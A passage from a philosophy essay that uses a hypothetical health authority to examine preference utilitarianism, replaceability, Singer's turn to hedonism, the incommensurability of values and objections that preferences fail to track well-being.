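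Other wishes do not require the person to be alive. Suppose Ana most wants the trees she has planted to cover a hillside in 200 years. Dying now would not frustrate this wish, so the wish, however strong, does not add to the case for saving her. It may still count after her death, since anyone who cut down the trees would thwart it. Singer cannot easily dismiss it on the ground that Ana would never know, because he has already said that not knowing does not matter when the wish is to go on living. He would have to say instead that only preferences about a person's own life affect how well that life goes.

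McMahan's main objection is that an account based on present desires leaves out goods that people do not yet want. A teenager may care little about what will matter to her at 50. Some people agree to have a child only to please their partner, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything they did before. He thinks the loss of such goods may be most of what makes death bad for people who die young.

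The obvious fix is to count the desires that Ana would form later as well, but this has an implication that McMahan finds clearly counterintuitive. If preventing future desires from arising and being fulfilled is bad, then failing to conceive a child is usually worse in this respect than letting an adult die, because the child would have had a whole lifetime of such desires.

### Replacing one person with another

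In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended meat eating by arguing that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since there would be no pigs without that demand. Singer calls this the "replaceability argument". On this argument, killing one animal does no overall harm if it makes room for another with an equally pleasant life. The argument works if we accept what he calls the total view, that we should aim for the largest total of what is good, including whatever new beings would add. It fails if we accept the prior existence view, which counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we do.

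The prior existence view would protect Ana, but it has a serious flaw. It holds that a possible child's happiness is no reason to conceive it, which seems to imply that the child's misery would be no reason against conceiving it. Singer therefore looks for a way to count possible people without making actual people replaceable. He accepts the replaceability argument for animals with no sense of their own future, and for humans at a similar mental level. He argues that persons are different because the birth of someone else does not make up for thwarting their wish to go on living.

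The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned this in a review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics*. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh Ana's desire to live, new preferences created to replace hers can't do the same. On this reasoning, the authority could spend its money on fertility treatment instead, and the resulting child would make up for Ana's death.

Singer replies that satisfying an existing preference is good, but creating a preference in order to satisfy it is not. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He compares creating a preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit.

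The two ways of counting give very different results. Suppose Ana has ten equally strong preferences about the future, and she will fulfil nine if she lives and none if she dies. The child would also have ten and fulfil nine.

| Outcome | Each fulfilled preference counts +1 | Each unfulfilled preference counts −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lives, no child | 9 | −1 |
| Ana lives, child born | 18 | −2 |
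| Ana dies, child born | 9 | −11 |
| Ana dies, no child | 0 | −10 |

If fulfilled preferences add value, the child's birth makes up exactly for Ana's death. If unfulfilled preferences only subtract value, the birth makes matters slightly worse, so the child cannot replace her. This second view also explains why many people think it is wrong to conceive a child who will suffer terribly but don't think there is a duty to conceive a happy one. The suffering child would have strong preferences that nobody could fulfill, while the happy child would have almost no unfulfilled preferences.

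But everyone has some unfulfilled preferences, so every birth makes the total worse, even if almost all of that person's preferences are fulfilled. Singer acknowledges that this implies it would have been better if none of us had been born. The ledger can even count against saving Ana if it includes the preferences she would form later. If she would form another 20 and fulfil only half of them, her survival would score −11, worse than the −10 for letting her die.

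Christoph Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the subtractive view as a general doctrine, which he calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. As quoted in *Antifrustrationism*, he says that we have obligations "to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". If only preferences matter, it follows that a world with preferences, however well its inhabitants live, is no better than a world without any.

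Singer does not accept this. He imagines a last generation that agrees to be sterilised and then uses up the planet's resources for its own enjoyment. If nobody minds being the last and no animals suffer, the plan comes out better on the ledger because it leaves no later debits. To show what is wrong with the plan, Singer compares a universe that never contains conscious life with one whose inhabitants enjoy love, knowledge and meaningful work but do not fulfil all their desires. He finds it obvious that the second is better. He cannot justify this judgment with the ledger, so he concludes that some things have value whether or not anyone prefers them. He concedes that a preference utilitarian could instead call the two universes equally good and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to reproduce.

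This escape makes it hard to keep a single scale. Singer admits that his view now contains two kinds of value and that he has no clear way to weigh one against the other. McMahan returned to the problem in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), arguing that any way of weighing them leads to trouble. If enough preference-independent value can outweigh frustrated preferences, as it must for having children to be permissible, then the happiness of enough new people can also outweigh Ana's desire to live. That makes her replaceable, though perhaps not by a single child. If no amount of such value can outweigh a frustrated preference, then the frustrations in every new life rule out having children.

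McMahan also rejects the ledger itself. If satisfying a desire only returns us to zero, a life can go badly or neutrally but never well. This is a strong objection to the ledger as an account of well-being, though Fehige's supporters could accept this consequence. McMahan thinks the best way to protect people like Ana is through moral constraints against killing that do not depend on a total. Such constraints would forbid the authority from killing her for the sake of new people, but they do not settle whether it should pay for her treatment or for someone else's.

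### Singer's move to hedonism

By the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer was no longer confident that preferences alone could answer these questions. He still considered himself a preference utilitarian when he began working with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek on *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), a defence of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Singer recalls in the interview *Twenty Questions* that her criticisms led him to abandon the view for hedonism. Her response to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they like, helped finally persuade him. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which seems to show that they care about more than how their lives feel.

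De Lazari-Radek and Singer connect the change to a question about reasons. A preference theory of the good is natural if all reasons for action start from what someone desires. They reject this view of reasons because it implies that people who do not care about distant strangers or future generations have no reason to help them. They also use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bart Schultz describes in his review of *The Point of View of the Universe*. Someone cares about future pain in the normal way, except that they are indifferent to any agony that will fall on a Tuesday. This person seems irrational, but a theory that begins with their present desires cannot explain why. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that if reason can show that something is worth wanting even when nobody wants it, it becomes more plausible that the good consists of desirable states of mind.

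This removes one motive for the preference view but doesn't refute the view. Someone could agree that there are objective reasons and still think that one of them is to give people what they want. The book itself recommends hedonism only conditionally, "if there is no satisfactory form of desire theory".

Singer says that the distinction between persons and other conscious beings no longer has direct significance for him, although killing persons may still be worse because it frightens others. With this change, Ana's plans would count only through the pleasure they brought, and her weariness would reduce her claim to treatment only if it made her life less pleasant.

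Hedonism does not solve the problem of replacement, however, because new people can supply pleasure just as they can supply satisfied preferences. McMahan argues that the problem depends on whether a theory counts benefits to people who would not otherwise exist, and that preference utilitarians and hedonists alike must choose whether to count them. Singer now leans towards the total view. He accepts that this commits him to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one.

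### Two patients with the same illness

Suppose the authority has found a common scale for people's preferences, on which each cure is still worth 0.2 and saving Ana is normally worth 1. If she is tired of living and her number falls to 0.3, two cures outweigh saving her. If she has long and achievable plans that raise it to 1.6, it takes nine. If it turns out that she could never have carried out those plans, the number falls again. Her illness, her life expectancy and the pleasure she would get from her remaining years could be the same in all these cases.

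Many people object to this because they think Ana has a right to life, which nobody should trade against the preferences of others or reduce because she is unambitious. McMahan complains that the number leaves out much of what she would lose, since she would later be glad of things she does not want now. A low number may also result from hardship, because people who have never had much may have learned to want little.

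Singer has a partial answer, taken from his teacher R. M. Hare. Hare distinguished critical thinking, in which we may consider any imaginable case, from the simple principles that should guide everyday decisions. People who calculate the consequences of each choice are often hurried, biased or mistaken, so they usually do better by following good general rules. A health authority could likewise count every patient's life equally, because officials who tried to estimate each patient's desire to live would make errors and alarm the public. Ana's life would then count as much as Dan's, but only because the rule is useful. An official who could judge the strength of their preferences accurately and in secret would have no utilitarian reason to treat the two lives as equal.

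## The case that some goods have no common measure

On Singer's theory, the number for Ana's death depends on what she wants from the future. Value pluralists doubt that such a number exists. They hold that there are several basic kinds of good, and many pluralists think no single scale could measure a life, a cure and a friendship. Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known modern statement of this position in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He argued that people often have to choose between equally ultimate ends, and that they lose something whichever they choose. If one scale could grade all values, we could in principle make moral decisions with a slide rule, and Berlin thought this contradicted what we know of ourselves as free agents.

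The variety of goods does not by itself prevent comparison, so pluralists need a further argument. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, Chang considers Mozart and Michelangelo, who worked in such different fields that it may seem impossible to say who was more creative. But Mozart was certainly more creative than a very bad painter, whom Chang calls Talentlessi, even though their fields are just as different. Similarly, saving Ana is better than curing a stranger's headache, although one benefit is a life and the other is an hour's comfort. Having only one kind of good would not guarantee comparability either. Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so even a theory that values only pleasure could leave some pleasures unranked.

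### The small improvement argument

Raz imagines someone who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang's version of his argument adds a pay rise of $10:

1. The career in music is neither better nor worse than the career in law.
2. The career in music with an extra $10 is better than the same career without it.
3. The career in music with the extra $10 is still not better than the career in law.
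4. Therefore, the two original careers are not equally good either.

The three premises imply that the careers are incommensurable, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If the careers were equally good, adding $10 to one would make it better than the other. The second premise is hard to dispute as long as nothing else about the career changes. The third assumes that $10 is too little to settle a choice between two ways of life. The first is the most open to doubt, because people who can't say which career is better may simply not know.

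An older version of the argument concerns preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. It is a more direct objection to preference utilitarianism because it doesn't depend on any claim about the real worth of music or law. Suppose that Ana, as a student, preferred neither career to the other, and would still have preferred neither if the music career had paid $10 more. She was not indifferent between them, because if she had been, the extra $10 would have made her prefer music. Her preferences violated the completeness axiom, so no single utility function can represent them.

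We can apply the argument to two rescues. Ana and Dan both need the last dose of a drug, and an official judges that saving Ana is neither better nor worse than saving Dan. The official then learns that the drug would also cure Ana's mild hay fever. This makes saving Ana slightly better than it was, but few people would say it makes saving her better than saving Dan. If they are right, the two rescues were not equally good before.

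Fairness could explain the reaction to this example. Someone may accept that it is slightly better if Ana lives without hay fever, and still think that hay fever should not decide which of two people with equal claims gets the drug. The choice between Ana and the cures avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose that after long thought the official judges 100 cures to be neither better nor worse than saving Ana. Curing 101 people is better than curing 100. If the official still does not think that 101 cures are better than saving Ana, then 100 cures and her life were never equally good. On the utilitarian sum, with each cure worth 0.2, five cures exactly equal saving Ana and six are better, a degree of precision that pluralists find unbelievable.

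### Price, dignity and the refusal to compare

The claim that a person has no price goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it. Skill and diligence at work, for example, have a market price because other people need them. Anything that is above all price and has no equivalent has dignity. Kant thought people have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral law.

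The distinction contains two ideas. One is that persons rank above anything that has a price, which is a fixed priority like Griffin's "trumping" and leaves the ranking complete. The other is that nothing can replace a person, not even another person, so the birth of a child would not make up for Ana's death. But the authority cannot use either idea to decide whether to save Ana or pay for the cures, because Ben is a person too, and relieving his pain is not like buying a commodity. Kant used dignity to explain how we must treat people, in particular that we must never use them merely as means, and he did not present it as a quantity for a health authority to increase.

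Griffin warns against concluding that goods have no common measure because a loss is irreplaceable. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream may find it easy to choose two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Nothing can replace the child she loses, but losing one may be exactly as bad as losing the other. Ana can likewise be irreplaceable even if there is a correct answer to how her death compares with the pain of 100 people.

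Raz gives a different argument, based on what relationships require. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is partly because refusing to compare companionship with money has a symbolic meaning within marriage and friendship. He calls the belief that they are incommensurable "itself a qualification for having certain relations". In his view, people who would name a price have chosen a kind of life that may be fulfilling in other ways but does not include companionship, and they have not made a mistake in reasoning. He therefore denies that companionship is worth more than money, because if it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Philosophers call this "constitutive" incommensurability, because the refusal to compare is part of what makes the good what it is.

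Chang finds this hard to believe. She asks whether she has lost all her friends by judging that a friendship is worth more than a dollar. She also notes that Raz's view makes incommensurability relative, so that friendship and money could be incomparable for one person and comparable for another. Friends may have a duty not to weigh their friendship against cash when someone makes an offer, but that duty doesn't settle whether the two are comparable. People who reject the offer seem to believe that friendship is much more valuable than money, or "emphatically" better, as Chang puts it. That belief would explain their indignation at least as well as Raz's view does, and it counts against his view because neither of two incomparable things is better than the other.

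The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion to Raz from a pragmatic theory of value. She holds that something is good if it is rational to value it, and that a comparison with no practical purpose is neither true nor false. She describes three situations in which there is no good reason to compare the overall value of two goods, and Chang objects to each.

- *The comparison may be pointless.* Anderson thinks it would be foolish and boring to rank every work of art by its aesthetic value. Chang replies that people sometimes do need to compare such goods. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings is an obvious case.
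- *It may be better to follow a whim.* Anderson's example is deciding how to spend a free Sunday afternoon. Chang replies that this covers only a small range of choices.
- *The goods may play different roles in our thinking.* Suppose you can save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says that people ordinarily ask what they owe to their mother and to their friend, without measuring one against the other. Chang replies that Anderson assumes comparable goods must have some valuable property in common, which they need not have.

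Chang's first reply applies to the health authority, which has to spend its budget and so cannot dismiss the comparison as pointless. Anderson could answer that the authority should ask what it owes to Ana and to Ben rather than which outcome contains more value. This is a real alternative to adding up preferences, but the authority would still have to decide which obligation is stronger when it cannot meet both.

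Anderson also says that goods such as friendship have a "status" rather than a "weight". Chang agrees that these goods can't be weighed in units but denies that this prevents comparison, since ranking doesn't require units.

### Parity

Chang accepts that for some pairs of options, such as the two careers, neither is better and they are not equally good, but she denies that they are incomparable. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable. The small improvement argument shows only that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not apply to the careers, which leaves room for her fourth relation, parity.

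Chang uses a "chaining argument" to argue that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She imagines a series of artists, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone as bad as Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with the last artist because he is clearly more creative. Chang then assumes that when two things are very different, a small change along one dimension cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is therefore also comparable with the next artist up, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, Chang concludes that they must be on a par.

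We can build the same kind of chain for the health authority. Curing one person is worse than saving Ana, so the two are comparable. If adding one more cure can never make the two programmes incomparable, then curing 100 people is also comparable with saving her. If neither programme is better and they are not equal, they are on a par.

The weak point is the assumption about small steps. It resembles the premise of an ancient puzzle, that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, which seems to imply that a single grain is a heap. The philosopher Luke Elson has asked whether Chang's argument has the same flaw. The chain of cures gives reason to suspect that it does, because someone could equally well assume that if a programme is worse than saving Ana, adding one more cure leaves it worse. It would follow that no number of cures could match her life, which Chang's argument is not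 meant to show. Chang needs a reason to accept that small steps preserve comparability while denying that they preserve "worse".

Parfit proposed a related idea, which he called rough equality and later imprecise equality. He imagined a novelist and a poet competing for a literary prize, neither worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first but not better than the novelist. Parfit thought some comparisons are imprecise in themselves and would remain so even for someone who knew all the facts. Chang insists that parity is a separate relation and not a rough version of equality, but the difference is hard to state precisely because Parfit said little about what imprecision is.

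How long parity lasts as the numbers grow matters more to the authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chang's view that a large enough improvement can usually end it. Two careers may be on a par, but one will become better if its salary rises enough. Similarly, 100 cures may be on a par with saving Ana while 10,000 are better. Chang also thinks that parity may persist in some cases however large the quantity. If Ana's life were such a case, no number of cures would be better than saving her, but saving her would not be better than the cures either.

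### Ignorance and vagueness

One reply to the small improvement argument is that the options are comparable, but we do not know how they compare. The philosopher Donald Regan points out that the argument always uses very different options, which are hard to judge. He argues that in such cases we are not entitled to the first premise, that neither career is better, and should say only that we are uncertain which one is.

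Chang answers with a hiring committee that has to compare a metaphysician and a moral philosopher. The members read the candidates' work, consult experts, discuss it at length, and conclude that neither candidate is more talented. She thinks this process gives them positive evidence for their conclusion, so they are not merely uncertain. Regan would have to say that everyone who makes such judgements is mistaken. The example helps Chang, but a committee might also fail to find a winner because the difference is real and too small to detect. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for someone's own preferences. People can misjudge what they want, but it is strange to suppose that a student with no inclination towards either career must have a hidden preference or be exactly indifferent.

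Broome replies instead by appealing to vagueness. If "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, it may be neither true nor false that 100 cures are better than saving Ana. This view needs no new relation of value, and it is already widely accepted that words can be vague.

Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Suppose that saving Ana is incommensurable with any number of cures between about 50 and 300. Because "better" is vague, the edges of this range should be blurred. Near the upper edge, it is false that saving Ana is better, but unclear whether the cures are. Broome then applies his "collapsing principle":

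*If it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.*

The cures are therefore better, so the case was not unclear. The same reasoning eliminates every other unclear case near the edges, so the incommensurable range must have sharp boundaries. Since "better" has no such boundaries, Broome concludes that there is no incommensurable range, only a range in which it is indeterminate which programme is better. The principle does not rule out that range, because it is not false of either programme that it is better.

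The collapsing principle has counterexamples. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) describe a sculptor soldering a new bronze crown onto a statue. Suppose the original bronze weighs 100 kg and the crown 2 kg. Halfway through the soldering, it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that the crown is part of the statue, so the statue weighs either 100 or 102 kg. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, and not clearly false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is therefore heavier than 100 kg. By the same reasoning, it is lighter than 102 kg. But a weight between the two would require only some of the crown to be part of the statue, which nobody thinks is the case.

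Carlson, in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), also calls Broome's principle dubious, and Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), describes a model in which vagueness and incommensurability can occur together. Broome has therefore not shown that vagueness rules out incommensurability, though vagueness may still be the better explanation of most alleged cases.

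Chang disagrees. In a chapter of the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, she argues that we can settle a vague case by arbitrary stipulation, for example by tossing a coin, but that some hard choices leave a "resolution remainder". If a survey needs to classify a man who is borderline bald, a coin toss leaves nothing more to ask. If the official tosses a coin between Ana and the cures, it still seems reasonable to wonder which programme was the right one. Dorr and colleagues reply that ordinary vagueness can be just as troubling. It is vague how much a career must offer before it counts as good, and we are no more willing to settle that question arbitrarily. This seems right, since the remainder may come from the importance of the choice, and vague questions can be important too.

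### Whether the word "better" requires comparability

Dorr and colleagues also argue for comparability from how people use comparative words. If Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's, we infer that Kyle's is better. That inference would fail if the papers were incomparable, because Taylor's would not be as good as Kyle's and Kyle's would not be better. Yet the inference seems equally safe with "healthier", "funnier" or a comparative we have never heard before. They conclude that comparability is part of the logic of comparatives, so if two things can be assessed for some quality, either one has more of it or they have it equally.

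Their second argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity. If Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Likewise, if one career is good and another is not, the first is better. This sounds trivial, but it conflicts with the small improvement argument:

1. Suppose a career in law is incomparable both with a career in music and with the same career in music plus $10. If this can happen at one salary, it should be possible at any other, with a suitably chosen career in law.
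2. Line up the careers in music from very badly paid to very well paid, in steps of $10. Some of them are good and some are not, so at some point a career that is not good is followed by one that is.
3. Take the career in law that is incomparable with both of these. If it is good, it is better than the career in music just below the line. If it is not good, the career in music just above the line is better than it.
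4. Either way, it is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the first step.

A pluralist who says that incomparability never occurs across the line between good careers and others would have to say the same about similar lines for "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best". But there is no reason why pay, music and law should be harder to weigh when two careers fall between the same lines than when a line separates them.

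Dorr and colleagues attribute the original intuitions to vagueness. When people say that neither career is better, they often mean that neither is definitely better. Defenders of incomparability tend to hedge similarly, saying that there are "no precise truths" or that the answer is "perhaps not clear". People also use "equally good" loosely. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that, if so, one more term of teaching would have made one of them better.

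Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintain that objects can be incomparable in value. Johan Gustafsson had already rejected the principle for "good" because it conflicts with incomparability. Pluralists who reject it have to explain why it seems so obvious. They might say that we have clear cases in mind, in which someone healthy is far healthier than someone who is not. Dorr and colleagues object that the general statement, "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy", sounds just as obvious, although it covers the unclear cases too.

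The linguistic arguments are a serious problem for anyone who claims that neither programme is better and that they are not equal, but they give less support to the utilitarian's numbers. The lottery method gave Ben's life in pain the value 0.8 because he was indifferent at that exact probability. If he has no settled view about any gamble with a chance of success between 0.7 and 0.9, the missing value cannot be derived from the grammar of "prefers". At most, the grammar implies that some value is correct, although nothing in his choices or thoughts determines which.

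*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives an argument against incomparability that does not depend on language. It shows that, given some plausible background assumptions, incomparability creates a conflict between two principles about lotteries. On the first, a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is a weak version of the Pareto principle, on which a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Harsanyi's argument for the sum also relies on a Pareto principle for lotteries, so pluralists who already reject that principle will find it easier to reject this one.

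### Incommensurability as an objection to utilitarianism

Utilitarianism may not be refuted even if some goods are incommensurable. Ben-Amitai (2006), in *The incommensurability of values thesis and its failure as a criticism*, separates two versions of the objection. In one, the utilitarian scale is valid but irrelevant or arbitrary. Ben-Amitai considers this criticism misguided, and it seems to concern something other than measurement. Someone who thinks satisfied preferences are the wrong thing to count would object even if we could measure them perfectly.

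In the other version, some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. Ben-Amitai argues that we cannot distinguish this from rough equality, so a utilitarian may be indifferent and choose either option. An authority that cannot rank Ana against 100 cures could then pick either programme without doing anything wrong.

This preserves utilitarianism as a guide to action but gives up the single number. Suppose the authority is indifferent between saving Ana and curing 100 people, and also between saving Ana and curing 101, but prefers curing 101 to curing 100. The authority cannot be comparing totals, because if saving Ana had the same total as curing 100 people, it would have a lower total than curing 101, and the authority would prefer the 101 cures.

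In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot thinks that talk of imprecise equality hides the real difficulty. He argues that competing values often have no determinate weights, so it may be impossible to justify the decision completely and impartially. If the authority chooses the cures, it can tell Ana's family that the decision was permissible, but not that the benefits to others outweighed her life, and another official could have saved her without making a mistake.

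Chang is more optimistic about utilitarianism, which she says needs comparability but probably not precise measurement in a single unit. That is true of a theory that only tells us to choose the best outcome, but preference utilitarianism finds the best outcome by adding, so it needs more than a ranking. If saving Ana and the cures are on a par, they are comparable in Chang's sense, but adding still gives the wrong result, because it always makes one option better or the two equal.

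The vagueness reply undermines the sum less, since we can keep adding even though the figures are inexact. If every value between 0.7 and 0.9 fits Ben's preferences equally well, and the others are like him, each cure is worth between 0.1 and 0.3. Three cures are then worth less than Ana's life on every figure in that range, and 11 are worth more. For seven cures, the answer depends on which figure we use. Parity would leave a similar gap in the middle, so the dispute between Chang and Broome makes little difference to an authority that only wants to know when it can rely on the sum.

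Many comparisons do not require a common measure. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend the principle that one thing is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. By this principle, saving Ana and also curing Ben is better than saving Ana alone. The pluralist's case is therefore strongest against an exact exchange rate between a life and a cure. It does not show that saving Ana is better than any number of cures, and people who believe this need a different argument, since they are already comparing the two.

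## The case that preferences do not track what is good

Suppose the pluralists are wrong, Ben can rank all his options, and the lottery method gives his life in pain a value of exactly 0.8. The authority then knows how much Ben wants the cure. A preference utilitarian also takes the number to show how much good the cure would do him. Many critics who accept the measurement reject this inference.

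Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- *The constitutive claim.* Satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well. Preference utilitarianism depends on this.
- *The evidential claim.* People's preferences are a good guide to what makes their lives go well, whatever that is.
- *The policy claim.* Governments should act on people's preferences, whether or not this makes their lives go better.

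A hedonist can deny that Ben's good consists in satisfying his preferences and still trust them as a guide to what he will enjoy. Someone who thinks Ben is wrong to refuse an operation can still deny that the authority may operate against his will. But respecting his refusal only gives Ben a veto over his own treatment. It does not explain why his wishes, added to those of other patients, should outweigh Ana's life.

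### Mistaken preferences

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and McPherson give two reasons why welfare cannot simply be the satisfaction of preferences. People with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them, and people do not always aim at their own good.

Suppose Ben refuses an operation for his pain because he believes it kills 30% of patients, when it really kills 2%. On his own scale the operation is worth 0.98, well above his present life. Respecting his refusal satisfies his actual preference but leaves him worse off by his own standards.

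Harsanyi answers this objection in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He separates a person's "manifest" preferences, which appear in behaviour, from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He includes only true preferences in his sum. Harsanyi thinks that when we say someone wants something bad for them, we can only mean that it conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

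This works well for the operation, because correcting one probability changes Ben's decision without changing his values. It works less well when he lacks experience rather than facts. If Ben has been in pain since childhood, he can't learn from a leaflet what life without it is like. The political theorist Jon Elster, in his chapter of the same book, considers giving more weight to the preferences of people who have experienced both options. But he notes that people who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would choose better between town and country, yet have less character of their own. A fully informed Ben might likewise be so different from the actual Ben that his preferences would be a poor guide to what is good for the actual Ben.

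### Strangers and commitments

Even a well-informed preference about another person can be satisfied without improving the life of the person who holds it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Years later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. If satisfying any preference makes a person's life go better, the cure improves Parfit's life, but he finds that implausible.

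The usual reply is to count only people's preferences about their own lives, the same restriction Singer needed for Ana's trees. The boundary is hard to draw, since Ana's wish that her children do well is partly about her own life as a mother. But the restriction rules out the example of the stranger, and most preference theorists can accept it.

People's preferences about their own lives can also go against their interests. Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguishes three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, 2005). If you try to stop someone from being tortured because the news makes you feel ill, you act from sympathy, and success will make you feel better. If the news doesn't make you feel worse but you try to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment.

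Suppose Ben and five other patients with the same pain all believe dying patients should come first. The authority asks which programme they prefer, and all six choose the one that saves Ana. They aren't distressed about her and would gain nothing from her survival. On the constitutive claim, with no restriction on what preferences may concern, saving her is best for Ben because it gives him what he most wants. Yet he will be in pain for the rest of his life, and he knew this when he answered. His choice cannot count as a sacrifice on this theory, because the theory implies that he has lost nothing.

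Sen criticizes using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral opinions and actual choices. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he writes that "the purely economic man is indeed close to being a social moron".

Harsanyi's theorem already separates a person's own ranking from their moral one, and he adds up only the utilities from the first. This lets him say that Ben made a sacrifice. But it also means that the authority should pay for the six cures, which are worth 0.2 each, or 1.2 in total, even though Ana and all six patients want it to save her. The preference utilitarian must either deny that the patients gave anything up or overrule a unanimous request.

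Sen himself objects that Harsanyi gives no basis for choosing between a person's two rankings when they conflict. Sen suggests that moral judgements require a ranking of rankings, in which people compare the sets of preferences they might have. Ben could then say that he would rather be someone who puts dying patients first, even if he sometimes fails to do so.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

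In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster uses the fox to introduce what he calls adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get, sparing themselves frustration. This adjustment differs from learning because the old preferences tend to return when the old circumstances do. It also differs from the deliberate self-training that Stoics and Buddhists recommend, which Elster thinks can leave a person's wants fully their own.

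Suppose doctors told Ben as a child that nothing could be done about his pain, and he gradually stopped minding his limited life. He would now accept at most a 5% risk of death to be cured, so his life in pain gets the value 0.95 and his cure is worth 0.05. It would take more than 20 patients like him to outweigh Ana, compared with six who had the same pain but grew up expecting treatment. An authority that added these numbers would do least for the patients who had already gone without help.

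Sen and Williams similarly argue that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water. They did not protest about their condition until a government programme taught them that it was unhealthy.

The lottery method may make such cases worse. Harsanyi defends it with the example of someone who risks their life escaping a despotic government to go to university. The risk is good evidence that education matters greatly to this person. But someone who stayed behind and came to believe that education was not worth having would take no risk for it, so the method would give education almost no value for them.

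Harsanyi can reply that true preferences are informed ones. If Ben's resignation depends on his belief that no cure exists, news of the treatment may end it. The women in Nussbaum's example also changed their minds when they learned more. Elster accepts that a utilitarian can deal with learning in this way, but he sees a problem with people who know both situations and simply prefer whichever they are in. A labourer might prefer the country while living there and the city after moving, so further information would not settle where he is better off.

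A utilitarian with a cardinal scale can still compare how satisfied the labourer is in each place. Elster objects with an example based on the Industrial Revolution. Suppose industry raised people's wants faster than their incomes, so that total satisfaction fell from 100 in the old villages to 90 in the new towns. The townspeople would not go back, because with their new wants village life would score only 60. A utilitarian comparing the two societies before industry arrived would have recommended the villages. Elster finds this unacceptable, because the new frustrations came from people no longer limiting their wants to what they had. He adds that if only satisfaction mattered, governments could solve social problems with tranquillisers.

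Elster's argument relies on the judgement that autonomous wants are worth some frustration, and he admits he has no general test for which wants are autonomous. He offers only the partial test that losing an option should not reverse a person's ranking of the others. For example, someone who would rather be a prisoner than a guard in a concentration camp might reverse this preference once inside. A utilitarian could reasonably ask why a theorist's view about autonomy should count for more than the villagers' contentment.

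Even so, the example shows that the number leaves out how a patient came to have his preferences. Two patients may both rate life in pain at 0.95, one because he gave up hope without noticing and the other because he trained himself to accept it. The authority would need to know this to discount only the first rating. People also care which preferences they have and can change even those attitudes, which Voorhoeve sees as a further problem. Ben might prefer before the training to go on hoping for a cure, and be glad afterwards that he had stopped. If both attitudes are well informed, the preference theory needs some other way to choose between them.

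### Preferences about how others should fare

Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguishes personal preferences, about what people will have or do themselves, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argues that adding their preferences counts the swimmers twice, once through the swimmers' own preferences and again through those of their admirers.

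The same can happen when Ana and Dan both need the last dose of a drug. Each would gain 1 from it. Ten neighbours who like Ana also want her to have it, each with a preference of strength 0.05. This raises Ana's total to 1.5 against Dan's 1, so she gets the dose and Dan dies because he is less popular. This seems to break the utilitarian rule that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one.

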